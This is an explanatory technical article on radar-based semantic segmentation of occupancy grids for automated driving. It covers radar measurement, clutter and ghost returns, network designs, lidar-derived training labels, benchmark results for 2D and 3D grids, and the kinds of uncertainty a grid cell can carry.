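# Uncertainty estimation for radar-based semantic segmentation in automated driving, and why it matters for safety

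## What does a car's radar measure, and what is an occupancy grid?

In radar-based semantic segmentation, an automated vehicle maps its surroundings by dividing the ground around it into small cells and using radar measurements to give each cell a label, such as free, occupied or unknown. A neural network usually assigns the labels, and some of them are wrong. Uncertainty estimation gives each label a number that indicates how reliable it is. This matters for safety because the planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed, may steer into a cell labelled free and hit an obstacle there if the label is wrong and no other sensor contradicts it.

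Many of these errors begin in the sensor, so the measurement comes first.

### Range, speed and angle

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) attributes this to their low cost and simple architecture. They work at around 77 to 81 GHz, where the wavelength is about 4 mm. The radar sends out chirps, which are waves whose frequency rises at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter is sending at a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the echo with the outgoing wave to get the difference between their frequencies, which is proportional to the delay. *Near-Range Environmental Perception for Inland Waterway Vessels* (2024) describes this process for car radars fitted to ships.

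If the frequency rises by *k* hertz per second, an object at distance *d* produces a difference frequency of 2*kd*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. For example, if a chirp rises 1 GHz in 50 microseconds, the echo from an object 50 m away returns after a third of a microsecond, and the difference frequency is about 6.7 MHz. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, sorts the echoes of many objects into range bins.

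Objects at nearly the same distance give nearly the same frequency. The radar can separate them only if their distances differ by at least *c*/(2*B*), where *B* is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies that the chirp covers. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) gives the derivation. The minimum difference is 15 cm for a bandwidth of 1 GHz and 3.75 cm for 4 GHz.

A single chirp is too short to show movement. A car approaching at 10 m/s covers half a millimetre in 50 microseconds, far less than a range bin. But this shortens the round trip by 1 mm, a quarter of the wavelength, so the phase of the echo (its position within the wave's cycle) shifts by a quarter turn from one chirp to the next. The radar calculates the speed from that shift, using a Fourier transform across several hundred chirps. With 400 chirps, which take 20 ms, it can distinguish speeds that differ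 by 0.1 m/s. *DREAM-PCD* (2023) gives the upper limit as the wavelength divided by four times the interval between chirps, which is 20 m/s in this example. Above that, the phase shifts by more than half a turn between chirps and the speed becomes ambiguous.

In this way, the radar measures radial speed, the part of the motion along the line between sensor and object. A cyclist crossing directly in front of the car has a radial speed close to zero.

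The radar measures an object's angle with a row of antennas. An echo from one side reaches the near end of the row slightly before the far end, and a further Fourier transform along the row converts this difference into a bearing. Each pairing of a transmitter with a receiver acts as one virtual antenna, so three transmitters and four receivers make twelve. *CARRADA Dataset* (2020), which describes a set of labelled radar recordings, gives a formula for angular resolution that reduces to 2/*N* radians for *N* antennas half a wavelength apart and an object straight ahead. Twelve virtual antennas in a row can therefore separate objects about 10 degrees apart, and a resolution of 1 degree requires about 115 antennas.

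A 3D radar measures range, radial speed and horizontal angle, and a 4D radar adds the vertical angle. Radar measures angle less precisely than distance. At 100 m, one degree spans about 1.75 m, roughly the width of a car, while the same radar may measure distance to within centimetres. The resolutions in the table come from Srivastav and Mandal, and the widths are calculated from them.

| Sensor | Horizontal resolution | Width spanned at 50 m | Height | Speed |
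|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D radar, near range | 4° | 3.5 m | no | yes |
| 3D radar, far range | 1.5° | 1.3 m | no | yes |
| 4D radar | 1° | 0.9 m | yes | yes |
| Solid-state lidar | 0.2° | 0.17 m | yes | no |
| Spinning 32-beam lidar | 0.1° | 0.09 m | yes | no |

### From a dense signal to sparse points

The three transforms produce a block of numbers, one for each combination of range, speed and angle. For a 3D radar the block can hold 32 million values, nearly all of them noise. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector picks out the rest. It slides a window over a map of range against speed and compares the power at each position with a threshold that adapts to the background. *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure step by step. The detector estimates the background from neighbouring positions, and the engineer chooses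 how far above it a signal must rise, which determines how often noise is mistaken for an object. Each signal that exceeds the threshold becomes a radar return, or detection, which is a point with a range, an angle, a radial speed and a strength.

This step discards most of the data. NVIDIA, which sells computers for automated vehicles, reports that one frame from its long-range radar takes up 6 MB as raw samples and 0.064 MB as points. Much of the discarded data is noise, but Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the threshold also removes weak responses before any learning starts. A network that receives only points cannot distinguish a pedestrian whose echo fell just below the threshold from empty road.

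### Faults that reach the map

A pedestrian returns a fainter radar echo than a bus, which has a large metal body, and the echo covers fewer range bins. The power of an echo also falls with the fourth power of the range. Mobileye (2024), a maker of driver-assistance systems, gives the example of a child 150 m from the car and a bus 10 m from it. Distance alone makes the child's echo about 50,000 times weaker than it would be at 10 m, and the child also reflects less than the bus.

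Other faults add objects. At a wavelength of 4 mm, guardrails, walls and the sides of vehicles behave like mirrors, and echoes that take an indirect path produce ghost returns. Srivastav and Mandal describe three kinds:

- A double bounce between the radar's own vehicle and another gives a false return at about twice the range and twice the speed. A car 20 m ahead that closes at 5 m/s acquires a ghost at 40 m that closes at 10 m/s.
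- Reflections between a vehicle's underside and the road give returns behind the vehicle and make it look longer than it is.
- A reflecting surface beside the road gives mirrored returns that appear to lie behind the surface.

Filters remove many, but not all, of these unwanted returns, which engineers call clutter. MATLAB's developers proposed a filter that follows returns over time, and it correctly identified 97% of static clutter and 80% of moving clutter in test data. FMCW radars on nearby vehicles also interfere with one another when their frequencies overlap.

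Occlusion leaves gaps in radar data. Radar sometimes detects a vehicle hidden behind another, which lidar and cameras rarely do, but it can also miss one. A lack of echoes from behind a parked truck is therefore not evidence that nobody is standing there.

Older radars also don't measure height. A 3D radar cannot separate a stopped car from the bridge above it, and Mobileye cites that scene as a reason to use radar with vertical resolution. Objects flat on the road pose a similar problem. The US federal emergency-braking standard, published in the eCFR, defines one such object, the steel trench plate that road crews lay over damaged pavement. The plate is metal, but a car can drive over it safely.

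The speed of a return often shows whether it comes from a road user or from the background. In *Dynamic Occupancy Grids for Object Detection*, Ronecker, Schratter and colleagues (2024) found that more than 90% of moving cars, large vehicles and two-wheelers in RadarScenes, a dataset of German urban driving, had radial speeds above 0.5 m/s. Only about 70% of pedestrians did, because people walk slowly and often cross the radar's line of sight.

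Vehicles carry radar despite these drawbacks because it has strengths that the other sensors lack: it measures speed directly, needs no light and has a long range. It also loses almost no power in fog. Under the fog formula that Srivastav and Mandal apply to lidar, a lidar beam keeps about 7% of its power after 200 m when visibility is 300 m, and less than a millionth when visibility is 50 m. In rain, their model shows radar losing slightly more power than lidar, though neither loses much. Wu and colleagues also warn that radar is not immune to precipitation.

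### The grid and its labels

An occupancy grid is a top-down map of the vehicle's surroundings, divided into equal cells that each hold an estimate of what is there. In its original form, which *Towards Inverse Sensor Mapping in Agriculture* (2018) credits to the roboticist Elfes, the estimate is the probability that the cell is occupied, from 0 (certainly empty) to 1 (certainly occupied). A value of 0.5 means the cell is equally likely to be empty or occupied.

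An inverse sensor model, which may be a hand-written rule or a network, converts each new measurement into such a probability for every cell. The grid combines successive measurements by multiplying their odds, so two scans that each give a cell 0.7 raise its probability to 0.84. *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023) lists this rule's assumptions, including that measurements are independent and that the scene does not change. A guardrail that produces the same ghost in scan after scan violates the independence assumption, and five scans repeating that error at 0.7 raise the cell's probability to 0.99.

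Semantic segmentation gives every cell a class label instead of just a probability, and the classes vary between papers. *Deep RADAR Inverse Sensor Models for Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps* (Wei, Yan and Schreier, 2023) uses free, occupied and unknown, on a map of 700 by 700 cells, each 20 cm wide. Ronecker and colleagues split occupied into static and dynamic. *NVRadarNet* (Popov, Gebhardt and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2022) combines data from eight radars in a grid of 25 cm cells that reaches 100 m in each direction. Its network was trained on lidar-derived labels that also mark some areas as unobserved or only partially observed.

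The network computes a score for each class in each cell. Its last layer usually applies the softmax function, which converts the scores *z* into shares that add up to 1. The share of class *i* is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all classes. For example, scores of 3 for free, 1 for occupied and 0 for unknown become shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The cell gets the label free, with a softmax confidence of 0.84. The shares depend only on the differences between the scores, which training determines, so the formula does not ensure that 84% of cells with this confidence are free.

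The label "free" needs the most care, because a cell marked free may still contain an object. A lidar pulse that returns from a wall has crossed every cell on the way, so those cells are empty. Ronecker and colleagues explain why the same reasoning fails for radar. The beam is wide, the waves pass through some materials, and the returns are too few to fill the map with rays, so a ray drawn to a distant return can erase an object that stands in between. *Automotive-Radar-Based 50-cm Urban Positioning* (2020) uses a deliberately pessimistic model in which radar provides no information about free space.

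That is too strict for a vehicle that has to find a drivable path, so most systems infer free space from context. Wu and colleagues ask that the output of such systems distinguish what the radar observed, what the model inferred and what remains unknown, because a missing return does not imply free space. A single probability per cell cannot make this distinction, because 0.5 may mean either that no measurement reached the cell or that measurements conflict. For this reason, Wei and colleagues chose a representation with a separate share for "unknown".

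Smaller cells do not help. *An Overview on Multimodal Wireless and Visual Sensing for Environment Reconstruction* (2026) observes that a return usually marks only part of an object and that a finer grid adds no measurements. At 100 m, an echo received by a radar with 1 degree of angular resolution could have come from any of nearly nine neighbouring 20 cm cells. The network has to fill in what the radar did not measure, based on how objects looked in its training data.

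### What vehicles do with the grid, and what errors cost

The most direct use of an occupancy grid is free-space detection. Popov and colleagues search outward from the vehicle in every direction for the first cell whose probability of occupancy reaches a set threshold, and take the distance to that cell as the limit of the drivable area. On their own test data, this limit was off by about 3 m on average. *Towards Inverse Sensor Mapping in Agriculture* notes that driver-assistance systems such as emergency braking can build on a grid that combines lidar and radar. According to *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2023), grids with clear outlines are suitable for finding parking spaces. For a lane change, the vehicle needs occupancy information for the cells beside and behind it, which its corner radars cover. The grid is also convenient for sensor fusion because camera,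 lidar and radar data can all contribute to the same cell.

An occupancy grid can also help a car avoid objects that a detector misses. A detector trained to find cars and pedestrians can miss a rolling tyre because its training data contained few of them. The tyre still occupies cells in the grid, so the planner can avoid those cells even if the object is never identified. Srivastav and Mandal present this as the main strength of occupancy methods. But it helps only if the network labels the cells correctly, and a learned network may be unreliable on rare objects too.

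If an occupancy grid wrongly marks an occupied area as free, the drivable area extends past a real object and the vehicle may not brake for it. If the grid wrongly marks a free area as occupied, the drivable area shrinks and the vehicle may brake needlessly, which endangers anyone behind it. Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles in May 2026 because of needless braking, though the fault was in the front camera's software, not in radar. Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026) cites 376 reports and four rear-end collisions, with four alleged injuries.

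In November 2026 the truck maker Paccar recalled more than 6,000 trucks whose forward radar could mistake stationary or slow objects in the left lane for relevant vehicles. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* traces the fault to software that lost its settings and reverted to a default. The default assumed the radar was further left than it was, so the software assigned real echoes to the wrong positions. Paccar knew of eight reports and no injuries. Soon afterwards the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gave carmakers two more years to meet its emergency-braking mandate for new passenger vehicles, saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

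Lowering the threshold for marking a cell as occupied makes the vehicle miss fewer objects but brake needlessly more often, and raising it has the opposite effect. No threshold removes both errors, which is the practical reason for wanting a separate measure of how reliable each label is.

### Radar hardware in 2026

Automotive radar is changing in two ways. One is imaging radar, a 4D radar with enough channels to give a detailed picture that includes height. Mobileye (2025) claims that its forward unit has more than 1,500 virtual channels and an angular resolution below 0.5 degrees, and that it detects road users at up to 315 m and potential hazards at up to 230 m. An unnamed carmaker plans to use the radar from 2028 for highway driving in which the driver may look away from the road. A car at 130 km/h covers 230 m in a little over six seconds. Half a degree spans 2 m at that distance, so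 a radar may well detect a tyre there but be unable to place it in the right cell. Arbe, a rival, offers 2,304 channels. An Arbe representative quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *IAA 2025* called radar in general noisy, low in resolution and hard to use.

The other change moves the processing out of the sensor. Most production radars still run the whole chain, including CFAR, inside the sensor and send out only points. In a centralized design, the sensor sends its raw samples to the vehicle's main computer. NVIDIA demonstrated this in March 2026 with five radars from the supplier ChengTech, which together deliver about 540 MB per second, compared with 4.8 MB for the equivalent points. The company claims that the design cuts the cost of each radar by over 30%. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Infineon starts production of CTRX8188F transceiver for centralized radar architectures* reports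 that the semiconductor maker began production in June 2026. In November, the Swedish trade site etn.se described an Infineon chip for corner radars with 4 GHz of bandwidth, which gives a range resolution of 3.75 cm.

Raw data lets a network use echoes that CFAR would have discarded, but it still differs between radars because antenna layout, waveform and the maker's own processing all affect it. Wu and colleagues caution that an algorithm trained on one sensor may learn that sensor's processing chain instead of the general structure of radar data.

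## How does a network turn radar returns into a labelled grid?

### One frame, step by step

*Method for Determining a Semantic Segmentation of an Environment of a Vehicle* (Braun, Luszek and Siegemund, 2022), a patent application from the car-parts supplier Aptiv, describes a network that labels the ground around a vehicle using several radars, for example four. The software puts the returns from all the radars into one coordinate system and assigns each return to the grid cell it falls in. For each cell, it records the number of returns and their average Doppler speed, distance, bearing and radar cross-section, which measures how strongly an object reflects radar regardless of its distance. If a cell has no returns, all five values are zero.

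Averaging the returns in a cell loses detail. If a pedestrian walks towards the radar at 1.5 m/s beside a parked car, and each contributes one return to the same cell, the average speed is 0.75 m/s, which describes neither of them. A speed of zero can also be ambiguous. Some networks use speeds corrected for the vehicle's own motion, as in *Simultaneous Clutter Detection and Semantic Segmentation of Moving Objects* (2023), which uses a grid of 512 by 512 cells of 40 cm. A cell containing only a parked car then has a speed of zero, as does an empty cell, and the network can tell them apart only by their other features.

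The network next combines neighbouring cells by convolution, which computes a new value for each cell as a weighted sum over the features of that cell and those around it. With a window of 3 by 3 cells and five features per cell, the sum has 45 terms, and the network applies the same 45 weights at every position in the grid. Each layer applies many of these sets of weights, called filters, to the output of the layer before, so a cell's values depend on a wider area with each layer. Braun and colleagues also use atrous convolutions, which leave gaps between the cells in the sum. If the nine cells are spaced six apart in each direction, the window is 13 cells wide, or 5.2 m on a grid of 40 cm cells, with no extra weights. The resulting values have no direct physical meaning, and what they encode is determined by training.

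The last layer gives each cell a softmax share for every class, and the class with the largest share becomes the label. Braun and colleagues use four classes: free, occupied, moving and unknown. An ordinary network has fixed weights and runs once, but the last layers of their network repeat the calculation with slightly different weights and average the shares. *Quantification of Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Environment Perception* (2023) also describes a radar network with variable weights.

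An experiment at General Motors shows how much the neighbouring cells contribute. In *Road Scene Understanding by Occupancy Grid Learning from Sparse Radar Clusters*, Sless, Cohen and colleagues (2019) compared a network with a simple ray-tracing rule that marks every cell before the first return as free and everything behind it as unknown. The network scored higher with a single radar scan than the rule did with any number of scans. It had learned to ignore some stray returns and to extend others into continuous obstacles. But it also produced patches of free or unknown space where there should have been none, which Sless and colleagues attribute to the network classifying each cell separately, with nothing to enforce consistency between neighbours.

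### Labels from lidar

To learn this, the network needs examples in which the cells already have the right labels. The grid in the General Motors study has 10,750 cells, and labelling thousands of such grids by hand would be slow, so Sless and colleagues derived the labels from a lidar on the same vehicle:

1. They combined all the lidar scans of a 20-second recording into one map, which fills in areas that are hidden or out of range in a single scan.
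2. They projected the points onto the grid, cleared cells with few points to remove noise and moving objects, and smoothed the result.
3. From the position of each radar, they traced rays outward. Cells before the first obstacle became free, the obstacle's own cells became occupied, and everything behind it became unknown (they call it "unobserved").
4. They marked some cells "ignore": those outside the radar's field of view and those beyond the outline of the lidar points.

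With 40 cm cells, a ray that meets a wall 20 m away crosses 50 free cells, then one or more occupied cells, then only unknown ones. Training and the test scores both exclude the ignored cells. Many of these cells lie where radar has returns but lidar has none, because the radar's range is longer. The network still labels them when the vehicle is driving, but the test scores don't measure how well.

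Training on lidar labels helps the network suppress radar clutter. The hand-written models that Sless and colleagues tested left isolated occupied cells on open road, apparently because of reflections from the road surface, and the network removed them. But the network also learns the lidar's mistakes. *Radar Occupancy Prediction with Lidar Supervision* notes that, in general, the lidar's range limits the range of the trained radar network, and results suffer where the two sensors physically detect different things.

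*Free Space Segmentation using Automotive Radar* (Hassan, Palffy and colleagues, 2025), a study by TU Delft and the chipmaker NXP, uses a labelling procedure that treats objects with no lidar return as free space. If the radar does detect such an object, the network is trained to ignore the echo. A separate network, trained on a public lidar dataset, first identifies the lidar points that belong to the road, and a clustering step then deletes isolated points as noise. These steps can also erase small debris, which is unfamiliar to that network and may have few points, so the researchers marked 16 debris objects, such as plastic cones, by hand. Among the errors that remained, some stretches of road were not labelled free because ground points had survived the filter, and some unknown cells were labelled occupied.

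Lidar detects only the near sides of a vehicle, which form an L, so Wei and colleagues filled in the whole rectangle in their labels. They also deleted occupied labels behind the first lidar return on each ray that had no radar return nearby, to keep the network from predicting nonexistent structures there. This area is mostly off the road, but an obstacle there that lidar detected and radar missed can disappear from the labels.

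Test labels usually come from the same procedure as training labels, so if the lidar misses an object and the radar network has learned to miss it too, the network's test score goes up.

### Rare classes and the loss

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the labels. A common loss is cross-entropy, which for each cell is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the share the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.17 for a share of 0.84 and 2.2 for a share of 0.11. The loss for the grid is the average over its cells, so common classes dominate it.

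Occupied cells are rare, making up only about 2% of the labels that Wei and colleagues used. On a map of 10,000 cells, 200 of them occupied, a network that never predicts "occupied" is right in 98% of cells. A network that finds 100 of the occupied cells and wrongly marks 100 others as occupied has the same accuracy but is far more useful to a vehicle.

One remedy is to multiply the loss of each occupied cell by a weight. In this example, a weight of 49 gives occupied and unoccupied cells equal influence. Another remedy is to train on the overlap between prediction and labels. The Dice loss uses twice the number of correctly marked cells, divided by the sum of the cells marked and the cells truly occupied. This ratio is 0 for the network that marks nothing and 0.5 for the one that finds half. The Lovász loss is a smooth approximation of intersection over union (IoU), the number of cells occupied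 in both the prediction and the labels, divided by the number occupied in either. The IoU is 0% for the first network and 33% for the second.

Wei and colleagues got their best results with the Dice loss. Sless and colleagues chose the Lovász loss, which scored within 0.001 of cross-entropy with carefully tuned weights but needed no tuning.

Weighting also changes what the softmax confidence means. Suppose 2% of the cells with a certain pattern of returns are occupied. With ordinary cross-entropy, the loss is lowest when the network gives these cells an occupied share *q* of 0.02. With a weight of 49 on the occupied class, the loss becomes −(49 × 0.02 × ln *q* + 0.98 × ln(1 − *q*)), which is lowest at *q* = 0.5. This error is on the cautious side, but the share no longer matches how often such cells are occupied. The Dice and Lovász losses are based on overlap and do not tie the share to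 a frequency either.

### What each kind of input leaves out

Networks for the same task receive different inputs. The table compares three networks that use radar points. Their scores can't be compared directly because the radars, grids and labels differ.

| Input | Value in each cell | Missing from the input | IoU occupied | IoU free | IoU unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered points from 20 scans (2019) | 1 or 0 | strength, speed, height, moving objects | 10.8% | 61.4% | 59.3% |
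| Points from one scan of one radar (2023) | 1 or 0 | strength, speed, height, earlier scans | 27.4% | 80.0% | 94.9% |
| 4D radar points from 5 scans (2025) | strength, speed, height, time | echoes too weak to become points | 55.1% | 73.8% | 32.3% |

**Clustered points.** Sless and colleagues used nuScenes, a public driving dataset whose five radars each report at most 128 clusters per scan, so one scan fills at most 1.2% of the grid. Combining 20 scans improved the mean IoU over the three classes (mIoU) by 16.7%, and adding more lowered it. They first used the measured speeds to remove moving objects, so the network maps only static obstacles. It did much better on occupied cells than the hand-written inverse sensor models, which reached at most 2.9%.

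The ray-tracing rule also beat the hand-written models. Sless and colleagues suggest that this is partly because it counts rays without any return as free, whereas the hand-written models leave them unknown. This assumption is unsafe for radar, but it raises the IoU because most of the space is free.

Wei and colleagues divide a single scan from one radar into a polar grid with 300 steps of angle and 350 steps of distance, each 0.36 degrees by 20 cm. Because the grid is defined relative to the radar rather than the car, the same network can be used with any radar of that type. When they tested it on a second set of radars, one of them mounted about a metre further to the side, mIoU fell by 0.3 to 5.2 points.

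They used single scans because they were working with motorway traffic, where a car at 125 km/h moves 1.7 m between scans. Combining two scans raised the IoU for occupied cells from 27.4% to 30.1%, but in one example the network treated the doubled returns of a moving vehicle as noise and erased the vehicle. In another, accumulated noise produced a false obstacle. With single scans, the network still missed many occupied cells. Of the cells that were occupied according to lidar, it labelled 39% occupied, 41% unknown and 20% free. A hand-written model labelled 49% of them free.

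In the Delft study, gathering points from five scans, which cover half a second, instead of one raised the IoU for occupied cells from 23.7% to 55.1%. Most recordings show the car approaching stationary debris, so there was little movement to blur. However, four scans (39.2%) did worse than three (46.5%), and the test set had only two scenes. Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that an object with no returns remains invisible however many scans the network receives.

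They also trained the General Motors network on their own data, where its IoU for occupied cells was 43.8%, four times its score on nuScenes. The sensor, the scenes and the labels can evidently matter more than the network. The network's design also matters, since on the same data a U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, scored 42.5% and the DeepLab network they chose scored 55.1%.

In *Semantic Segmentation-Based Occupancy Grid Map Learning With Automotive Radar Raw Data*, Jin, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) gave the network raw data, in the form of a map of range against Doppler speed, instead of points. Up to 50 m, it performed about as well as a network of the General Motors type. Between 50 and 100 m, its IoU was about 30 points higher. This fits the physics, because an echo from 100 m is 16 times weaker than one from 50 m, so the detection threshold removes more of the distant echoes.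 However, raw data depends on the particular radar, so such a network may be hard to transfer to another sensor.

Earlier work also learned from dense radar data. *Probably Unknown* (2018) trained a network on raw radar scans with partial lidar labels, and *Deep, spatially coherent Inverse Sensor Models with Uncertainty Incorporation* (2019) added an evidential output.

Some newer methods improve the points before they reach the grid. Wu and colleagues describe CORENet, which learns from lidar which measured returns to keep, and R2LDM, which generates new points and makes the cloud six to ten times denser. CORENet's points keep their measured speed and strength. The points that R2LDM adds are predictions, and a later network that treats them as measurements lacks a way to separate them from what the radar observed.

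### Three-dimensional grids in 2026

Recent networks also divide the space above the ground into voxels, which are cells with a height as well as a length and width, and label each one. According to *RadarGSOcc* (Goenawan, Paek and Kong, October 2026), an earlier network, RadarOcc, was the first to predict these labels from the 4D radar tensor, the dense block of signal power over range, two angles and speed.

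RadarGSOcc first shrinks the tensor. For each position in space, it keeps the three highest power values across all speeds, the speeds at which they occur, and the mean and variance of the power. It then keeps only the 250 strongest values at each distance. Using the tensor avoids the CFAR threshold, but this selection can still remove a pedestrian's faint echo when many echoes at the same range are stronger. One branch of the network processes mainly power and another mainly speed. Attention layers, which let each position draw on selected other positions, combine the two branches. The network then labels each voxel in a grid as one of 14 classes or "empty". The grid has 128 by 128 by 14 voxels of 40 cm and reaches 51.2 m ahead.

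The training data comes from K-Radar, a public dataset of 4D radar tensors. Goenawan and colleagues used a lidar network trained on nuScenes to label 5,910 training frames and 1,781 test frames. They then corrected the labels for vehicles and other road users using K-Radar's hand-drawn boxes, which more than doubled the number of voxels in those classes. They discarded labels when the lidar network's confidence was below 0.8, so the benchmark leaves out many of the harder voxels. In a manual check of 525 voxels, 91.8% of the labels were correct, ranging from 99.2% for drivable area to 69.7% for terrain. The sample contained only 16 car voxels and five truck or bus voxels, too few to judge the accuracy of those labels with much confidence.

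*4DRC-OCC* (Ninfa, Palffy and Caesar, 2026) combines radar points with images from a single camera. The network estimates the depth of each part of the image, uses that depth to place the image features in the voxel grid, and joins them there to the radar features. In two of the three versions, radar distances also help to estimate the depth. The researchers labelled the roughly 30,000 samples in their dataset, Perciv-scenes, automatically with a 128-beam lidar and a pre-trained lidar network. To reduce noise, they gave isolated voxels the class of their neighbours, which could also remove small objects. They acknowledge that the labels remain noisy.

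The table shows IoU in percent for both studies. The lidar and camera columns are included for comparison. The last column gives results for the version of 4DRC-OCC with the highest weighted mIoU, which weights each class by its number of voxels.

| | K-Radar: RadarOcc | K-Radar: RadarGSOcc | K-Radar: lidar | Perciv: camera | Perciv: radar | Perciv: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied, any class | 36.4 | 38.2 | 54.3 | 35.1 | 39.1 | 44.5 |
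| mIoU | 6.7 | 7.6 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Weighted mIoU | 21.9 | 25.5 | 38.9 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 32.7 |
| Drivable area | 40.4 | 42.2 | 51.5 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| Vegetation | 16.3 | 21.2 | 43.0 | 16.0 | 21.1 | 25.3 |
| Car | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 23.7 | 17.9 | 33.5 |
| Truck (K-Radar: truck or bus) | 0.6 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 7.0 | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| Bicycle | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 29.1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 14.4 |

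RadarGSOcc's lead over RadarOcc comes mainly from large surfaces such as road and vegetation. It scored higher on trucks and buses but lower on cars, and when these classes were merged into one vehicle class, its IoU was 2.6%, compared with 6.5% for RadarOcc. The table shows the best of three training runs by weighted mIoU. The average over the three was 23.8% for RadarGSOcc and 20.9% for RadarOcc, and RadarGSOcc's results varied more from run to run.

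Scores for road users on K-Radar are close to zero even with lidar, which normally detects cars well, so part of the difficulty may come from the labels or the shortage of examples. The test set has 4.6 million labelled voxels, of which 2,867 belong to pedestrians and 35 to bicycles.

On Perciv-scenes, radar alone was better than the camera at detecting whether a voxel was occupied, but it hardly recognised pedestrians. Adding the camera raised pedestrian IoU from 0.3% to 14.4%. Removing height information lowered the mIoU of the simplest fusion version from 15.5% to 14.5%. Ninfa and colleagues write that fusion achieves more than the sum of the two sensors' scores, which is true for bicycles but not for cars or drivable area.

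The two datasets are too different for their results to be ranked against each other. Goenawan and colleagues rebuilt the simplest version of 4DRC-OCC and trained it on K-Radar, where its mIoU was 4.6%, less than a third of the original figure. The original code was not public, so they could not check whether their version matched it.

Speed is another limitation. RadarGSOcc processes 3.1 frames per second, slightly fewer than RadarOcc, so a car at 130 km/h travels almost 12 m between two outputs.

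All the labelled K-Radar scenes in the benchmark were recorded in normal weather, because lidar labels are unreliable in rain or snow. For bad weather, Goenawan and colleagues measured the share of voxels each network marked as non-empty. In fog, this share fell from 29.8% to 9.5% for a lidar network and hardly changed for RadarGSOcc. In snow, RadarGSOcc's share also fell, from 26.5% to about 15%. The researchers also compared the mix of predicted classes with the mix in normal weather, and radar stayed closest. Neither measure shows whether the labels are in the right place. The researchers point out that a network would score perfectly on the class comparison if it ignored its input and always produced the normal mix.

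### One label per cell

Labelling each cell with the class that has the largest share discards the other information in the shares. A cell with shares of 0.46 for free, 0.44 for occupied and 0.10 for unknown is labelled free, and so is a cell with 0.99 for free. A planner that receives only labels can't distinguish the two cells. The difference doesn't affect IoU either, because IoU depends only on which class is chosen, not on the size of its share.

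The label "unknown" does not solve this. In the lidar labels it mostly means that a cell lies behind an obstacle, so a network can be very confident that a cell is unknown. The network can also be unsure about a cell in plain view and still label it free.

A system can instead pass on the shares. Wei and colleagues do this when they build a map from successive scans, using the softmax output as evidence that a cell is free or occupied. This preserves the difference between a share of 0.46 and one of 0.99. But IoU does not measure how often the network is right about cells with a given share, so the shares remain untested.

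## What kinds of uncertainty can a grid cell have?

A cell may have the same shares, 0.5 for free and 0.5 for occupied, either because its echo was ambiguous or because the training data contained no such object. Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the measurement, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the network has not learned. Suitable training data could reduce epistemic uncertainty, but more data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. The standard survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster, who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% based on little data.

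### Five causes

A 3D radar receives much the same returns from a stopped car as from a bridge above the road. If 30% of such returns in the training data come from cars, the best the network can do is give these cells a 0.3 probability of being occupied, and more recordings would not change this. This uncertainty is aleatoric. A 4D radar would remove most of it by measuring height. Random noise in the signal also causes aleatoric uncertainty, which combining scans reduces if the noise differs from scan to scan.

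Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what a network has learned, for example about e-scooters. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), which is mostly about cameras, notes that many datasets contain no e-scooters, so a detector would generally classify the riders as pedestrians. Likewise, a radar network trained without examples of steel trench plates has had no chance to learn that a car can drive over them. Conditions can also be unfamiliar, for instance when an ageing sensor starts to produce different data. Switching to a better radar does not remove this kind of uncertainty and may add to it, because the network has not learned from the new radar's data.

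The radar may receive no echoes from behind a parked truck. More training data would only improve the network's estimate of how often somebody stands behind a truck, whereas driving two metres further might show whether someone is there. The uncertainty is therefore irreducible for a network that receives one fixed scan but reducible for a vehicle that can move. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty as an analyst's decision about where to stop refining the model, rather than a property of the world.

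It can also be unclear where a return came from, as with the distant echo that fits about nine neighbouring cells. Suppose an object fills exactly one of the nine, and each is equally likely. Every cell then has an 11% probability of being occupied and is labelled "free", so the object disappears from the map although the radar detected it. Separate probabilities for each cell can't express that one of the nine must be occupied. A second viewpoint helps locate the object because the bearings from the two positions cross.

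The last cause is unreliable training labels. In a manual check by Goenawan and colleagues, about 8% of the lidar-derived labels were wrong. If such errors occur at random among similar cells, the network learns to give the correct class a probability of about 0.92, which looks like the effect of measurement noise. But if the lidar always misses a certain kind of object, the network learns to label the cells it occupies as free with high confidence, and the output gives no sign of the error.

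| Cause | More training data | Better radar | New viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise or ambiguity | no | yes | often |
| Object or condition not learned | yes, if the data includes it | no | sometimes |
| Cell hidden from the sensor | no | rarely | yes |
| Unclear origin of a return | little | yes | yes |
| Doubtful labels | only with better labels | no | no |

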